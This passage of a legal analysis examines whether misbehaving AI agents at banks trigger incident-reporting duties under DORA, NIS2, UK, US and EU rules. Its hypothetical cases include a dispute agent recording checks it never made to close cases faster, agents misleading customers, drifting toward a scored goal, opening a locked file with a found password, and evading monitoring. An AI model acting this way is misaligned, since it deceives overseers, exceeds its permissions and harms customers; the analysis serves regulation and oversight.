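DORA's definitions give some support to that reading. Article 3(5) defines "ICT risk", the wider category of dangers that firms have to manage. It includes circumstances that may compromise the security of network and information systems, of "any technology dependent tool or process", of operations, or of the provision of services. An agent that pursues the wrong goal fits easily into this list. Article 3(8), which defines "ICT-related incident", repeats only the first item. A lawyer could reasonably infer that a firm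 must manage the other dangers but need not report them as ICT-related incidents. The payment definition in Article 3(9) strengthens the inference because it omits the security condition, which would be odd if the condition excluded nothing.

The contrary argument starts with DORA's definition of "security", which comes from Article 6(2) of NIS2 and differs from the everyday sense. In the Council of the European Union text, systems are secure if they can withstand "any event" that might damage the four properties of data or services, though only "at a given level of confidence". "Any event" includes one that begins inside the system. Article 6(1) also counts digital data as part of a network and information system if the system's devices store or process it for their operation, use, protection and maintenance. The bank's case files probably qualify. If an agent can fill them with false notes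 for more than two weeks unstopped, the bank's systems have failed to resist an event that compromised their data.

Even if any loss of integrity proves a failure of security, the security condition would still add something to the condition about harm. This matters because lawyers try to avoid readings that make part of a law redundant. The security condition would exclude harm that has nothing to do with the bank's systems, such as a strike that closes its branches. It would also allow for ordinary error, because systems have to resist events only at a given level of confidence. Suppose a bank approves a model knowing that it misreads one payslip in a thousand. When the model makes that mistake, it has arguably not fallen below the level the bank accepted. An agent does fall below that level if it regularly reports checks it never made.

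Supporters of the wider reading might also point to Article 9(3), which requires firms to protect data from "poor administration, processing-related risks and human error". None of these involves an attack. But Article 9 is about managing risk, and a sceptic could reply that it only reflects the wider definition of ICT risk.

DORA's text leaves the question open. Where an agent has corrupted data, the wider reading is more convincing, because it follows from the definition of security that DORA adopts. It is much less convincing where every record is accurate and only the quality of the agent's decisions has declined. To call that a compromise of security, a firm would have to argue that its service had lost "integrity", which isn't a natural way to describe poor judgement.

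### A service that runs without doing its job

DORA requires only an adverse impact on a service. The UK definition uses the stronger word "disrupts", which normally suggests an interruption, and many of the FCA's examples involve customers who can't log in or make payments. Customers using the dispute agent could still submit disputes and received answers, probably sooner than before.

The FCA's reporting form allows a broader meaning. Its types of service disruption include loss of integrity through manipulation, corruption or destruction, as well as loss of availability. The reconciliation example also begins with a control that doesn't work as it should, although customers in that case eventually lose access to their money. So it is fair to say that the bank disrupted its dispute service when it left 14,000 customers' disputes unchecked. The arrears agent is a harder case because it still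 assesses every customer. The bank is therefore delivering the service, but with a growing bias.

Alternatively, the bank could rely on the part of the definition that deals with customers' data. It would still need to find a disruption of its own operations, because both parts require one. But this requirement can't be very demanding. The FCA would expect a report if malware on a customer portal compromised sensitive data, and it notes that data losses of this kind may not affect an important business service. If an event can disrupt a firm's operations without affecting its important services, the falsification of thousands of case files probably can too. The FCA also refused requests for a higher reporting threshold for data loss, because such losses can significantly affect consumers and firms.

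### Four behaviours, seven tests

The table applies these arguments to four kinds of misaligned behaviour in their simplest form:

- **False statements:** a chat agent tells customers that a savings account has no withdrawal penalty, because reassuring answers raise its satisfaction score.
- **False records:** an agent records checks that it never made.
- **Excess access:** an agent uses a password it found to open a locked customer file, which it reads but doesn't change.
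- **Goal drift:** over many months, an arrears agent comes to favour the repayment plans that close cases soonest, but it records every plan correctly.

"No" means the words of the definition exclude the behaviour. Every other entry is an interpretation that a supervisor or court could reject. The payment row covers cases where the data or service concerns payments.

| Definition | False statements | False records | Excess access | Goal drift |
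|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, ICT-related incident | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| DORA, payment-related incident | Arguable | Probably | Probably | Arguable |
| NIS2 incident | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| UK operational incident | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| US computer-security incident | No | Probably | Arguable | No |
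| SEC cybersecurity incident | No | Arguable | Probably | No |
| GDPR personal data breach | No | Arguable | Probably | No |

Excess access most resembles an intrusion, so it fits the definitions best, except under the US bank rule. The agencies dropped policy violations as a separate basis for an incident, so a bank needs to find actual harm. It could argue that a file is still confidential if only the bank's own software has read it and it never left the bank. The opposing argument is that a file loses its confidentiality as soon as anything reads it without permission.

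False statements mostly fall outside the definitions because they leave the bank's data intact, including the log, which accurately records what the model said. The best argument for including them is that an information service has failed if it misinforms people. This argument is strongest under DORA's payment definition, Article 3(9), which requires only an adverse impact on the service, without a compromise of security. The case for including goal drift is also strongest there. Article 3(9) is therefore the first definition to check for a bank whose agent misleads customers about payments.

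An agent's behaviour may fall into more than one column. If the arrears agent starts to record plans as "affordable" without doing the calculation, its drift has produced false records. If the chat agent supports a false answer with details from another customer's account, it has disclosed personal data. A firm that puts an event in one of the weaker columns should therefore check for altered records and improper disclosures before concluding that there was no incident.

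A firm may still have to notify someone when the entry is "No". Other financial rules, including the SEC's Regulation SCI for market systems, require notice even without an outage or breach, and the AI laws have their own definitions.

### The dispute agent

Under DORA's general definition, the false closures are a series of linked events that the bank did not plan. If managers had told the agent to skip the checks to clear a backlog, the event would have been planned and the definition would not cover it, even though the bank's conduct would have been worse. The closures also had an adverse impact, since they left case files inaccurate and customers without a proper review. The remaining condition is security, and on the wider reading of that condition, the bank has an ICT-related incident.

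The bank may not need that reading, because it is also subject to Article 3(9) and the agent was dealing with disputed charges. Article 3 does not explain what "payment-related" means, but records that help decide whether a customer gets a payment back are a natural example. If they qualify, the bank would have a payment-related incident even if the argument about security failed and it had no ICT-related incident.

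NIS2 may apply to the cloud company that hosts the agent, but that company could argue that its service worked properly and that its customer is responsible for the false notes.

In the UK, the bank probably has an operational incident, because the notes relate to identifiable customers outside the firm and the files are now wrong. It probably also has a computer-security incident under the US bank rule, because the harm to the information has already occurred and its cause is irrelevant. The bank couldn't treat the episode as only a breach of internal policy, because the false notes are a separate harm from the broken instruction.

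It is less certain that the behaviour meets the SEC's definition. The false notes plainly put the integrity of the bank's information at risk, but for the definition to apply, the bank must also accept that its own agent's closures were unauthorised. The evidence for this is fairly strong, since the agent had no permission to close a case it had not checked.

The GDPR is the weakest fit. The agent altered case files containing personal data, but the GDPR's definition does not use NIS2's broad meaning of security. The bank could plausibly treat the false notes as a failure of accuracy rather than a security breach.

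If it is only arguable that a behaviour meets the definition, the bank is usually safer treating it as an incident and then considering the threshold. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC encourage banks to contact their regulator when in doubt, and generally don't expect to take supervisory action over a mistaken notification.

Most of these results would change if the agent had skipped the same checks but marked each case "closed without review". The 14,000 customers would be no better off, but the records would be true. The integrity argument would no longer apply, and neither would most of the bank's reasons to report under the US bank rule, the SEC's rule and the GDPR. In the EU and the UK, the bank would have to decide whether the failure to review disputes was enough on its own.

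## Is it serious enough to report?

When a bank's agent has caused an incident in the legal sense, the bank has to report it only if it is serious enough. DORA measures seriousness mostly in numbers. The UK regulators ask the firm to judge what harm the incident might do, and under the US rules, reporting depends on whether the incident's effects are material.

### DORA's test for a major incident

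DORA requires firms to report "major" incidents. Under the European Commission's thresholds, an incident is major only if it affects a critical service. It must also either involve "successful, malicious and unauthorised access" to the firm's systems that may result in data losses, or meet at least two of six criteria. The same test applies to ICT-related incidents and to the payment-related incidents defined in Article 3(9).

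An incident affects a critical service if it touches systems that support a critical or important function, touches a financial service that needs authorisation or that authorities supervise, or involves malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, an industry body, asked whether an incident had to meet all three conditions, and warned that otherwise nearly every incident at a regulated firm would be major. The European supervisors jointly answered that any one is enough, in a reply published by the EBA, the EU's banking authority.

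The industry's fear was exaggerated, because most incidents must still meet two of the six criteria. But the answer means that the critical-service condition excludes very little at a bank. An agent that handles payments, loans or deposits would almost always meet the condition, though one that schedules staff training would not.

The table lists the six criteria and the dispute agent's results. Meeting any one figure or condition in a row satisfies that criterion, and each row counts only once.

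| Criterion | Threshold | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients, or over 100,000 of them; over 30% of its financial counterparties; over 10% of the daily average number or value of its transactions; or any especially important client or counterparty | Clients: no (8.75%). Transactions: unclear |
| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; or a likely loss of clients that materially affects the business | Possibly |
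| Duration and downtime | Over 24 hours in total, or over 2 hours' downtime of an ICT service that supports a critical or important function | Yes (about 18 days) |
| Geographical spread | An impact in at least two EU member states | No |
| Data losses | Damage to any of the four data properties that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements | Probably |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses over €100,000, actual or likely | Probably (€180,000) |

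Firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities. Most qualified as major under the criterion for duration and downtime or the one for clients, counterparties and transactions. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, while the dispute agent affected 14,000.

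### The dispute agent under DORA

The dispute agent affected about 14,000 of the service's 160,000 customers, too few to meet the client threshold, which requires more than 16,000. The bank can't leave out customers who received an answer, because the European Commission counts everyone whom the incident "adversely impacted" as well as those who could not use the service.

The percentage also depends on what the bank calls a service. If it treated card disputes as a separate service with 130,000 users, and all the false closures were card disputes, the share would rise to 10.8% and the agent would meet the criterion. A bank should therefore define its services before an incident, when it has no reason to prefer one answer.

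The transaction threshold is harder to apply. The disputed charges had already gone through, so the affected transactions would be the refunds that the bank should have paid but didn't. The rule compares affected transactions with a daily average, but it doesn't explicitly limit the count to one day. If the bank adds up affected transactions over the whole incident, an agent that interfered with 0.6% of each day's transactions would pass the 10% mark in 17 days. The bank would have to count the missing refunds to find out whether it had met the threshold.

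A firm measures an incident's duration from when it occurs to when the firm resolves it. If the firm doesn't know when the incident began, it counts from detection, but if it later learns of an earlier start, it has to use the time in its logs. At 09:00 on 19 April, the bank might think the incident is only minutes old. Once the logs show false closures on 1 April, the incident is about 18 days old and well past the 24-hour limit. Most hidden misbehaviour will meet this criterion because nobody notices it for days. There was no downtime, but it wouldn't have counted separately because it belongs to the same criterion.

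Whether the bank's costs exceed €100,000 depends on which ones count. The European Commission's list includes staff time, legal and forensic advice, lost revenue and compensation to customers, but excludes everyday running costs and the cost of improving the business afterwards. The firm may not deduct money it recovers. If €80,000 or more of the bank's €180,000 went on a better monitoring system, the remainder would not exceed €100,000. It is doubtful whether refunds the bank owed anyway count as a cost of the incident, but compensation for the delay would count.

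The bank should also include in its costs the hours its own staff spend on the incident. The European Supervisory Authorities cite official guidance that this time counts even if the firm had already assigned the staff to incident work. Firms reported no costs for almost 40% of major incidents in 2025, which the authorities suspect reflects reporting mistakes.

The false notes probably meet the data-loss criterion too, if they count as a loss of integrity. EU payment law gives customers a right to a prompt refund of payments they did not authorise, and a bank can't reliably honour that right if its files describe checks that never happened. The same failure could count towards the reputation criterion, which includes a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements. It would be odd for one breach to meet both of the criteria that DORA requires, although the text doesn't forbid it. The European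 Commission tells firms assessing reputation to consider how visible an incident has become or is likely to become, so a failure that nobody outside the bank has noticed is a weak basis for that criterion.

The bank doesn't need to resolve this, because duration and cost make two criteria. If too much of the €180,000 turned out to be for improvements, data losses could replace cost as the second criterion.

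### What could change the DORA result

That conclusion assumes that the agent affected a critical service. Deciding whether to refund a payment is part of providing a regulated payment service, so the bank would have a weak argument if it claimed that handling disputes is back-office work that needs no licence. DORA's definition of a critical or important function also covers "defective" performance that would materially impair the firm's compliance with financial services law, so the bank could not defend itself by showing that the service stayed up.

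The conclusion also assumes that the bank had an incident. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, asked about customers who fall for phishing emails in their private inboxes. It pointed out that nearly all such cases would be reportable if they counted as incidents, because the fraudster gains malicious access to an account. The supervisors replied, in an answer the EBA published in February 2026, that such phishing is not an incident if it does not affect the firm's services, and so cannot trigger the thresholds.

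The same would be true of the dispute agent if a supervisor decided that the false notes did not compromise the bank's security and that dispute files were not payment-related data.

If the agent had honestly marked each case "closed without review", the data-loss criterion would probably not apply. The duration and cost would be the same, so the event would still be serious enough to report if it met the definition.

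Early detection makes a bigger difference. The agent affected about 780 customers a day on average over 18 days. If the analyst had noticed the problem within a day and the bank had fixed it immediately, the incident would have stayed below the duration threshold and probably the cost threshold.

### Judgement in place of numbers in the UK

Under the regime that starts in March 2027, a UK firm must report an operational incident if it reasonably believes the incident poses a risk of any one of three outcomes. The first is that consumers suffer what the FCA calls "intolerable levels of harm", from which they cannot easily recover. The second is harm to the safety and soundness of the firm or other market participants. The third is harm to the stability or integrity of markets, or to confidence in the UK financial system.

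Banks and insurers must also consider the thresholds in the PRA's *Operational resilience* (2026). These concern the firm's safety and soundness, the protection of insurance policyholders and, for larger insurers and systemically important banks, the stability of the financial system. The PRA has no separate test for harm to bank customers, so a bank may have to report an incident to the FCA alone.

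The FCA added the idea of reasonable belief after a consultation in which about 43% of 65 respondents disagreed with its proposed thresholds. Some feared that vague wording would lead firms to report minor events. The FCA replaced "could cause" with "poses a risk" and said it expects firms to act reasonably on the information they have. A firm may at first decide that an incident falls below the threshold, then change its mind as the incident grows, without being penalised for waiting. But a bank that decided not to report because its agent had recorded the work as complete in its own notes would struggle to argue that its belief was reasonable.

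Respondents also asked for numerical thresholds, which they thought would make decisions more consistent. The FCA refused, saying that thresholds would become too complex because they would have to suit firms of vastly different sizes and types, and that they would conflict with its focus on outcomes. Firms can set their own internal thresholds, but they can't leave an incident unreported solely because it falls below an internal severity level.

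A drawback of the FCA's approach is that two similar banks could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent. Numerical thresholds do not entirely solve this problem. The European Supervisory Authorities still found differences in reporting practice between sectors and countries in DORA's first year. One firm applied the criteria so unusually, and for so long, that it inflated the total for its whole sector.

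For payment firms, the FCA does give some idea of scale. In its first case study, it would expect a firm to report a cyber incident that locks users out of their accounts for more than two hours. The incident affects over 10% of the firm's usual payment transactions, worth more than £100,000, and over 10% of its users, more than 5,000 people. The FCA would also expect a report if a software change stopped payments at shop tills and affected either more than 25% of a firm's transactions or more than £5 million of them. In the third case study, a supplier's failure stops customers receiving income payments, and the firm reports it because it affects either more than 25% of the firm's users or more than 50,000 of them.

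These figures match the levels in the EBA's 2017 guidelines for payment firms, with pounds in place of euros, although the FCA has now disapplied those guidelines. The figures illustrate incidents that firms should report and do not set a minimum, but a compliance officer with no other numbers will probably treat them as a guide.

By that guide, the dispute agent is a borderline case. It affected more than 5,000 people, but fewer than 10% of the service's users, and nobody lost access to an account. How badly it hurt them matters more. Most customers could recover easily once the bank reopened their cases and paid what it owed, but a customer who lost a month's rent to a fraudulent charge might not. The FCA tells payment firms to consider the nature of the users affected as well as their number, so the bank would need to check how much money was in dispute and which customers were vulnerable.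 A few hundred cases of severe hardship could justify a report, because the UK test has no minimum number of victims.

The other two FCA tests are unlikely to be met. A cost of €180,000 does not endanger a bank, and a problem with its dispute service would not normally reduce confidence in the financial system.

The PRA's guidance, at least read literally, favours reporting more strongly. The PRA expects a report where an incident could stop a firm meeting its legal obligations or compromise its ability to safeguard customers' data. That includes data "becoming inaccurate or incomplete", and the guidance doesn't require that anyone made an unauthorised change. The dispute agent's false notes fit that wording well. But the PRA describes these as factors that help firms interpret its thresholds. The threshold itself is still a risk to the bank's safety and soundness, and inaccurate notes in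 one service fall some way short of that.

The PRA also considers that its threshold has likely been met if the firm has formally escalated the incident to senior management or the board. This is a sensible test for outages, which people usually escalate because customers are suffering. It is less reliable for AI, because one bank's board might ask to see every case of an agent falsifying its work, while another bank's engineers might correct the agent's reward without telling anyone above them.

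So the bank would probably have to report the dispute agent's behaviour under DORA, if that behaviour met the definition, but might reasonably decide not to file an incident report in the UK. The bank could still have to tell the FCA through another channel.

### Material effects in the US, and the NIS2 figures

Under the US bank rule, a bank must notify its regulator of a computer-security incident that has "materially disrupted or degraded" its ability to carry out banking operations or to serve a material portion of its customers, or is reasonably likely to do so. The rule also covers such disruption to business lines whose failure would cause a material loss of revenue, profit or franchise value, and to operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability.

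"Degraded" is a helpful word for AI incidents because a service can get worse without stopping. The dispute service was degraded, but the 14,000 customers are less than 8.75% of all the bank's customers and the financial loss is minor, so the bank probably doesn't have to report the incident. That could change if the same agent also decided fraud claims across all of the bank's accounts.

The rule is more precise about suppliers. A company that provides banking services to a US bank must tell the bank about an incident that has materially disrupted or degraded those services for four or more hours, or is reasonably likely to. If a supplier ran the dispute agent, 18 days of unchecked closures would easily meet the four-hour minimum, although the supplier might argue that the degradation wasn't material.

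The SEC's rule for listed companies uses the general test of materiality in US securities law. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The test sets no fixed sum, and the SEC expects companies to consider direct costs, damage to reputation and customer relationships, and the prospect of lawsuits or investigations. An investor in a large bank would be unlikely to care about €180,000, but might care a great deal if the bank had told the market that its agents would replace half its operations staff and then discovered that the agents were faking their work.

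In a 2024 implementing regulation, the European Commission set fixed NIS2 thresholds for some digital suppliers. An incident at a cloud company is significant if it causes direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. It is also significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if the incident compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data and affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. If the dispute agent ran on a cloud service with thousands of business customers, false notes at one bank would fall far below these thresholds.

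### Malicious access with no attacker

DORA's malicious-access rule has no minimum for the number of clients affected, the duration or the cost. The European Commission wanted it to cover intrusions whose effects are not immediately known but may later prove serious. It is difficult to know when the rule applies to misaligned agents, because an agent can enter a system without authorisation even if no person tried to break in.

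In the example of the agent that opens a locked customer file with a password it found, the access was successful and unauthorised, and it may have led to a loss of confidentiality. The event lasted a minute, affected one client and cost almost nothing. It would meet at most one or two of the other criteria, and only if the bank could connect it to a regulatory breach. Whether the bank must report will therefore usually depend on whether the access was "malicious".

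The European Commission does not define "malicious". The word's ordinary meaning suggests an intent to harm, and the surrounding rules support this reading. The Commission's explanation of how firms should assess cyber threats refers to the "capabilities and intent of threat actors". The rule also requires malice in addition to a lack of authorisation. An agent that opens a locked file because it needs an address to finish its task has exceeded its authority, but it is hard to call that malicious.

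A reasonable counterargument is that an agent's behaviour can be malicious even if no human intended harm. Security engineers call software malicious because of what it does, and they rarely ask about anyone's state of mind. In the UK AISI incident, no human wanted Mythos 5 to attack a public software project, but the project's maintainer faced the same danger as from a human attacker. If an agent breaks through a bank's access control and then hides what it has done, the bank urgently needs to find out what the agent read, copied or changed, as it would with a human intruder. The European Commission seems to have had these cases in mind in its explanation.

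On the current wording, the narrower reading is better for an agent that only takes a shortcut. The wider reading would count every successful breach of an agent's permissions that might cause data losses as a major incident, and a bank with hundreds of agents could have many of these in a month. The wider reading is more persuasive when an agent evades monitoring or sets out to damage or extract data, because the agent's conduct then closely resembles an attack. Even then, applying the word where no person meant any harm would stretch its meaning, and the European Supervisory Authorities have not published an answer on this question.

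The difficulty disappears if there is a human adversary. If an outsider hides an instruction in a document and the agent opens a locked file because of it, the access is malicious because the outsider intended it, even though the agent carried it out. The same is true if an employee who wants to steal information from the file tricks the agent into opening it.

The bank may not know at first whether anyone was behind the agent's behaviour. If the evidence is unclear, it is safer to treat the access as malicious and report it. The FMA's *ICT-related incidents*, a guide from Austria's financial supervisor, explains that a firm can send a notice to reclassify an incident it later decides was not major. Unlike DORA, the NIS2 figures refer to "suspectedly malicious" access, which avoids some of this difficulty by letting a supplier act on a suspicion.

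The dispute agent does not raise the problem, because it used its own credentials. The bank can rely on the six criteria.

### Adding up small harms

An AI agent can make the same harmful decision thousands of times, and each instance may be trivial. The bank's duty to report often depends on whether it can, or must, count them together.

Suppose the bank treated each day of the dispute agent's behaviour as a separate incident. Each would involve about 780 customers and €10,000, and would last no more than 24 hours. None would meet the thresholds for clients, duration or cost, although together they meet two of the three. A bank could therefore avoid reporting almost any slow failure if it were allowed to split the failure into small enough incidents.

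DORA prevents this in two ways. The false closures are linked events, so they already count as one incident. The bank must also combine smaller incidents it has recorded separately if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major incident. The European Commission requires firms to check for such patterns every month, but exempts the smallest firms and some others that follow a simplified version of DORA. The EU's rules on reporting forms, which Springlex (2025) reproduces, require firms to provide the information on these incidents in aggregated form.

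The word "apparent" is useful because a bank can rarely prove within a month why a model behaved as it did. The false closures share a pattern, which is enough to give them the same apparent cause even if the bank hasn't settled whether the reward or something in the model's training was responsible.

The cause is harder to define when several agents are involved. For example, the bank's dispute agent and loan agent might use the same underlying model and both record checks they never made. If the bank describes the cause as "a reward for closing disputes", the loan agent's behaviour has a separate cause. If it describes the cause as "the model falsifies checks under pressure to finish", both agents' behaviour has the same cause. A sensible way to choose between these descriptions is to ask what would stop the behaviour. If changing the dispute agent's reward stops its false notes but doesn't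 affect the loan agent, there are probably two causes. If only a new version of the model stops both, there is probably one.

The UK has no six-month window. The FCA and the PRA look at the cumulative impact of linked events, so a firm would judge the risk from the whole series, even if no single event posed much risk. In the US, the SEC's example of a series of related occurrences is several attackers exploiting the same weakness in a company's systems. A model flaw that causes the same unauthorised action in thousands of cases is quite similar.

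Under DORA's rule on recurring incidents, the bank can add up the harm from separate events only if each event is itself an incident. If a chat agent gives ten thousand customers a misleading answer about savings accounts, and a misleading answer does not meet the definition of an incident, the bank cannot count those answers together under the rule.

None of these rules adds up harm across firms. The European Supervisory Authorities explain that when one event affects several firms, each reports only if the event is major for that firm. If a supplier's failure is major for many firms, it can produce dozens of reports, which the supplier may sometimes file on their behalf. The UK rules also apply to each firm individually, even within the same group. If ten banks used the same dispute agent and each had 14,000 affected customers, the total would be 140,000, well above DORA's absolute limit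 of 100,000, but no bank would meet the client criterion. Each bank might still report because of duration and cost. But if each had caught the behaviour within a day, the supervisor might receive no reports of the shared fault.

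## Reporting duties that need no outage or breach

Some misaligned behaviour is not legally an incident. The chat agent that misinforms savers and the arrears agent that drifts towards quick repayment plans, for example, probably fall outside most of the definitions. Other behaviour meets the definition but does too little harm to pass the threshold. In either case, the firm may still have to tell a supervisor, because several financial reporting duties apply when a firm breaks a rule, loses control of its systems or puts customers at risk, even if nothing has stopped working.

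### Systems that break the rules

Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), an SEC rule for the technology behind the US securities markets, comes closest to covering misaligned behaviour directly. It requires notice of disruptions, intrusions and "systems compliance issues". *§ 242.1000 Definitions*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines a systems compliance issue as an event that has caused a system to operate in a way that breaks securities law or the organisation's own rules or governing documents. This can happen while the system is fully available and secure.

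Suppose a stock exchange's rules require a review of every alert about suspicious trading, and the exchange uses an agent to do the reviews. The agent starts closing alerts unread and recording that it found nothing wrong. Because the regulation covers market surveillance systems, the exchange has a systems compliance issue, whatever caused the agent's behaviour. The exchange would have broken the same rule if the agent had openly marked the alerts "unread", so the issue doesn't depend on the deception.

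Goal drift counts once it causes a system to operate outside the rules. Before then, the exchange might still have a disruption, which includes an event that "significantly degrades" a system's normal operation. It is less clear whether disobeying only a system prompt counts, because a prompt is not obviously one of the exchange's rules or governing documents.

eCFR's *§ 242.1002 Obligations related to SCI events* requires the exchange to notify the SEC immediately once a responsible senior manager has a reasonable basis to conclude that such an event has occurred. Events with little or no effect on the exchange's operations or on market participants are exempt from immediate notice. The exchange must keep records of these events and send the SEC a quarterly summary of minor disruptions and intrusions, but the summary need not include minor compliance issues. The SEC might therefore never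 learn of a few falsely closed alerts unless it asked for the records.

Regulation SCI applies to exchanges, clearing agencies, the larger alternative trading systems and a few other market institutions, but not to banks or ordinary brokers. The SEC proposed extending it to large broker-dealers (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes to Expand Reg SCI*, 2023), but withdrew the proposal in June 2025 (Proskauer, *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*; Free Writings, 2025).

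### The FCA's general duties

UK firms have much broader duties. Principle 11, one of the FCA's basic rules, requires a firm to deal openly with its regulators and disclose anything about itself that the FCA would reasonably expect to be told. Under *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements*, a chapter of the FCA's handbook, this includes "any significant failure in the firm's systems or controls". If an agent has misled its overseers for weeks, the bank's controls have probably failed in this sense, even if no data was damaged and no service was interrupted. Slow drift in a model's behaviour can also count as a control failure if the bank should have noticed it.

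Rule SUP 15.3.1R is more specific. A firm must notify the FCA immediately if it learns of any of four things:

- a failure to meet the basic conditions of its authorisation;
- a matter that could significantly harm its reputation;
- a matter that could affect its ability to keep providing adequate services and could cause serious detriment to a customer;
- a matter that could have serious financial consequences for the UK financial system or for other firms.

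The rule also applies if the firm has information reasonably suggesting that one of these things may have happened or may happen in the foreseeable future. The firm should weigh how likely the event is against how bad it would be.

The arrears agent could fall under this rule, although it probably falls outside the definition of an operational incident. A bank that steers struggling borrowers into plans they cannot afford is arguably failing to provide an adequate service, and some of those borrowers could suffer serious detriment. One such borrower would be enough, because the rule refers to "a customer". The chat agent is more likely to fall under the rule because of harm to the bank's reputation, if thousands of savers discover that the bank misled them.

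Two other rules in the same chapter fit misbehaviour by AI agents well. SUP 15.3.11R requires notice of a significant breach of an FCA rule. To judge significance, a firm must consider how often the breach happened, what it implies about the firm's systems and controls, and whether the firm was slow to identify it. Hidden misbehaviour by an agent usually happens often and takes a long time to discover. SUP 15.3.17R requires immediate notice of significant irregularities in a firm's "accounting or other records, whether or not there is evidence of fraud". A bank can apply that test to falsified records without deciding whether the agent was authorised to edit them or what it intended.

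The FCA added figures to its Principle 11 guidance on 1 June 2026. GRIP's *FCA updates guidance on when to make a notification* describes the change as widening the circumstances in which firms must consider notifying the FCA of redress problems. The FCA now expects notice if a firm considers that a problem may adversely affect at least 40% of a product's customers, or may cost two or more consumers over £10,000 each. It also expects notice if the firm may have to pay redress of £10 million or half the product's annual revenue, or if complaints rise in a way that suggests a systemic problem. These are examples, not minimums, so a firm can't decide against notifying the FCA merely because it falls below all of them.

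A new version of the chapter takes effect on 18 March 2027, the day the UK's incident regime starts. The general duties will continue alongside that regime, since the FCA refers firms to both Principle 11 and SUP 15.3.1R in its guidance on incident reports.

### Violations at US brokers

FINRA is the self-regulatory body for brokers in the United States. Under its *4530. Reporting Requirements*, a member firm must report within 30 days of when it concludes, or reasonably should have concluded, that it has violated a financial law, rule or standard of conduct. This duty applies only if the firm's conduct has an actual or potential widespread impact, or results from a material failure of its systems, policies or practices that involves numerous customers, multiple errors or significant sums.

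A broker's advice agent might gradually come to recommend funds with high fees because the broker scores it on revenue. This goal drift becomes reportable when the recommendations breach the broker's duties to its customers on a large enough scale. If the agent also invents reasons for its recommendations, the broker may have broken rules on record-keeping or fair dealing. Misleading the broker's own compliance staff would not be reportable unless it led to a violation.

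FINRA's reporting rule is stricter for people than it probably is for AI agents. A firm must report "multiple instances of any violative conduct" by an individual who works for it. The rule has no separate test for software, so a firm would presumably treat an agent's conduct as its own and report only a widespread impact or a material failure. A firm would therefore be more likely to have to report a human adviser who falsified thirty records than an agent that did the same.

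Uncertainty also delays a FINRA report more than a report to the FCA. FINRA's *Rule 4530 Frequently Asked Questions* lets a firm hold off reporting while it gathers facts, provided it doesn't intentionally or negligently prolong the investigation. The firm has nothing to report if a reasonable person with the available facts could not tell whether a violation had occurred. Under the FCA's SUP 15.3.1R, a reasonable suggestion that something may have happened is enough to require a report.

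### Trading algorithms in Europe

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, addresses the danger of algorithms behaving unexpectedly, but mostly by requiring controls rather than reports. *Surveilling for disorderly trading* (2018), a post on the blog Trust Street, summarises the rules. An investment firm must have controls that stop its trading systems from sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. It must also test that its algorithms "do not behave in an unintended manner" before it deploys or substantially updates them. The quoted phrase is close to a definition of misaligned behaviour, but it sets a standard for testing, and a firm doesn't have to report each later departure from it.

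Firms must notify their national authority that they engage in algorithmic trading, as FIA's *MiFID II* explains. This notification does not identify algorithms that have gone wrong.

Article 54(2) of *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) puts the duty to report on the trading venue's operator, which must immediately inform its authority of significant breaches of the market's rules, disorderly trading, conduct that may indicate market abuse, and disruptions. A more detailed EU regulation, which Better Regulation reproduces, limits this duty to significant events that could jeopardise the venue's role in the market's infrastructure, except where abuse is suspected. The FCA has a similar list of warning signs for UK venues, including prolonged interference with price discovery and the failure of safeguards against the risks of algorithmic trading.

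A trading agent could therefore deceive its own firm without triggering any of these provisions. If it hid its losses from the risk team while placing ordinary orders, the venue would see nothing unusual, and the firm's duties under Article 17 concern its controls. If the agent instead learned to move the price by placing orders it meant to cancel, the venue would have to report conduct that may indicate abuse, even if nobody could prove the agent's intent.

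Many agents in finance also fall outside the definition of algorithmic trading. According to RegAlert, an algorithm must determine at least one parameter of an order, such as its price or timing, and one that only alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count. So a research agent that gave a trader false reasons to buy would not be engaged in algorithmic trading.

### Near misses

A near miss causes no reportable harm, so incident rules rarely require firms to report it. Yet it may give a supervisor the earliest evidence of a dangerous tendency. Suppose an AI loan agent writes 5,000 false affordability notes and a human reviewer catches every one. The bank has avoided harm, but another bank using the same model without a reviewer might not.

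Under the FCA's incident guidance, firms can leave two kinds of near miss off the form. One is a potential incident that the firm prevented, such as a failed attempt to overwhelm its website with traffic. The other is a real incident that the firm contained before it reached a threshold. In either case, the firm should still consider whether Principle 11 or SUP 15.3.1R requires notice, and should send any notice through its usual supervisory contact. The FCA can therefore learn about the loan agent through a conversation or a letter, but without the standard fields that would let it compare cases across banks.

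India's FREE-AI report of 2025, by a committee advising the country's central bank, recommends "a tolerant, good-faith approach to encourage timely disclosure" in the financial sector (quoted in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). This is advice to the bank, not an instruction from it, so it gives firms no legal right to leniency.

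Under Korea's 2026 AI guidelines for the financial sector, as Schwab and colleagues describe them, financial companies should report immediately when an AI incident that risks becoming systemic has occurred or may occur, so a concern about the future is enough. Schwab and colleagues add that the firm does not have to exercise its own judgement first. That seems too strong, because someone at the firm has to decide whether the problem could become systemic, and few problems at a single bank would. The guidelines are also voluntary, with no fixed deadline and no penalty for failing to report.

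None of the twenty jurisdictions imposes a binding duty to report AI near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI risk incidents and sharing near misses.

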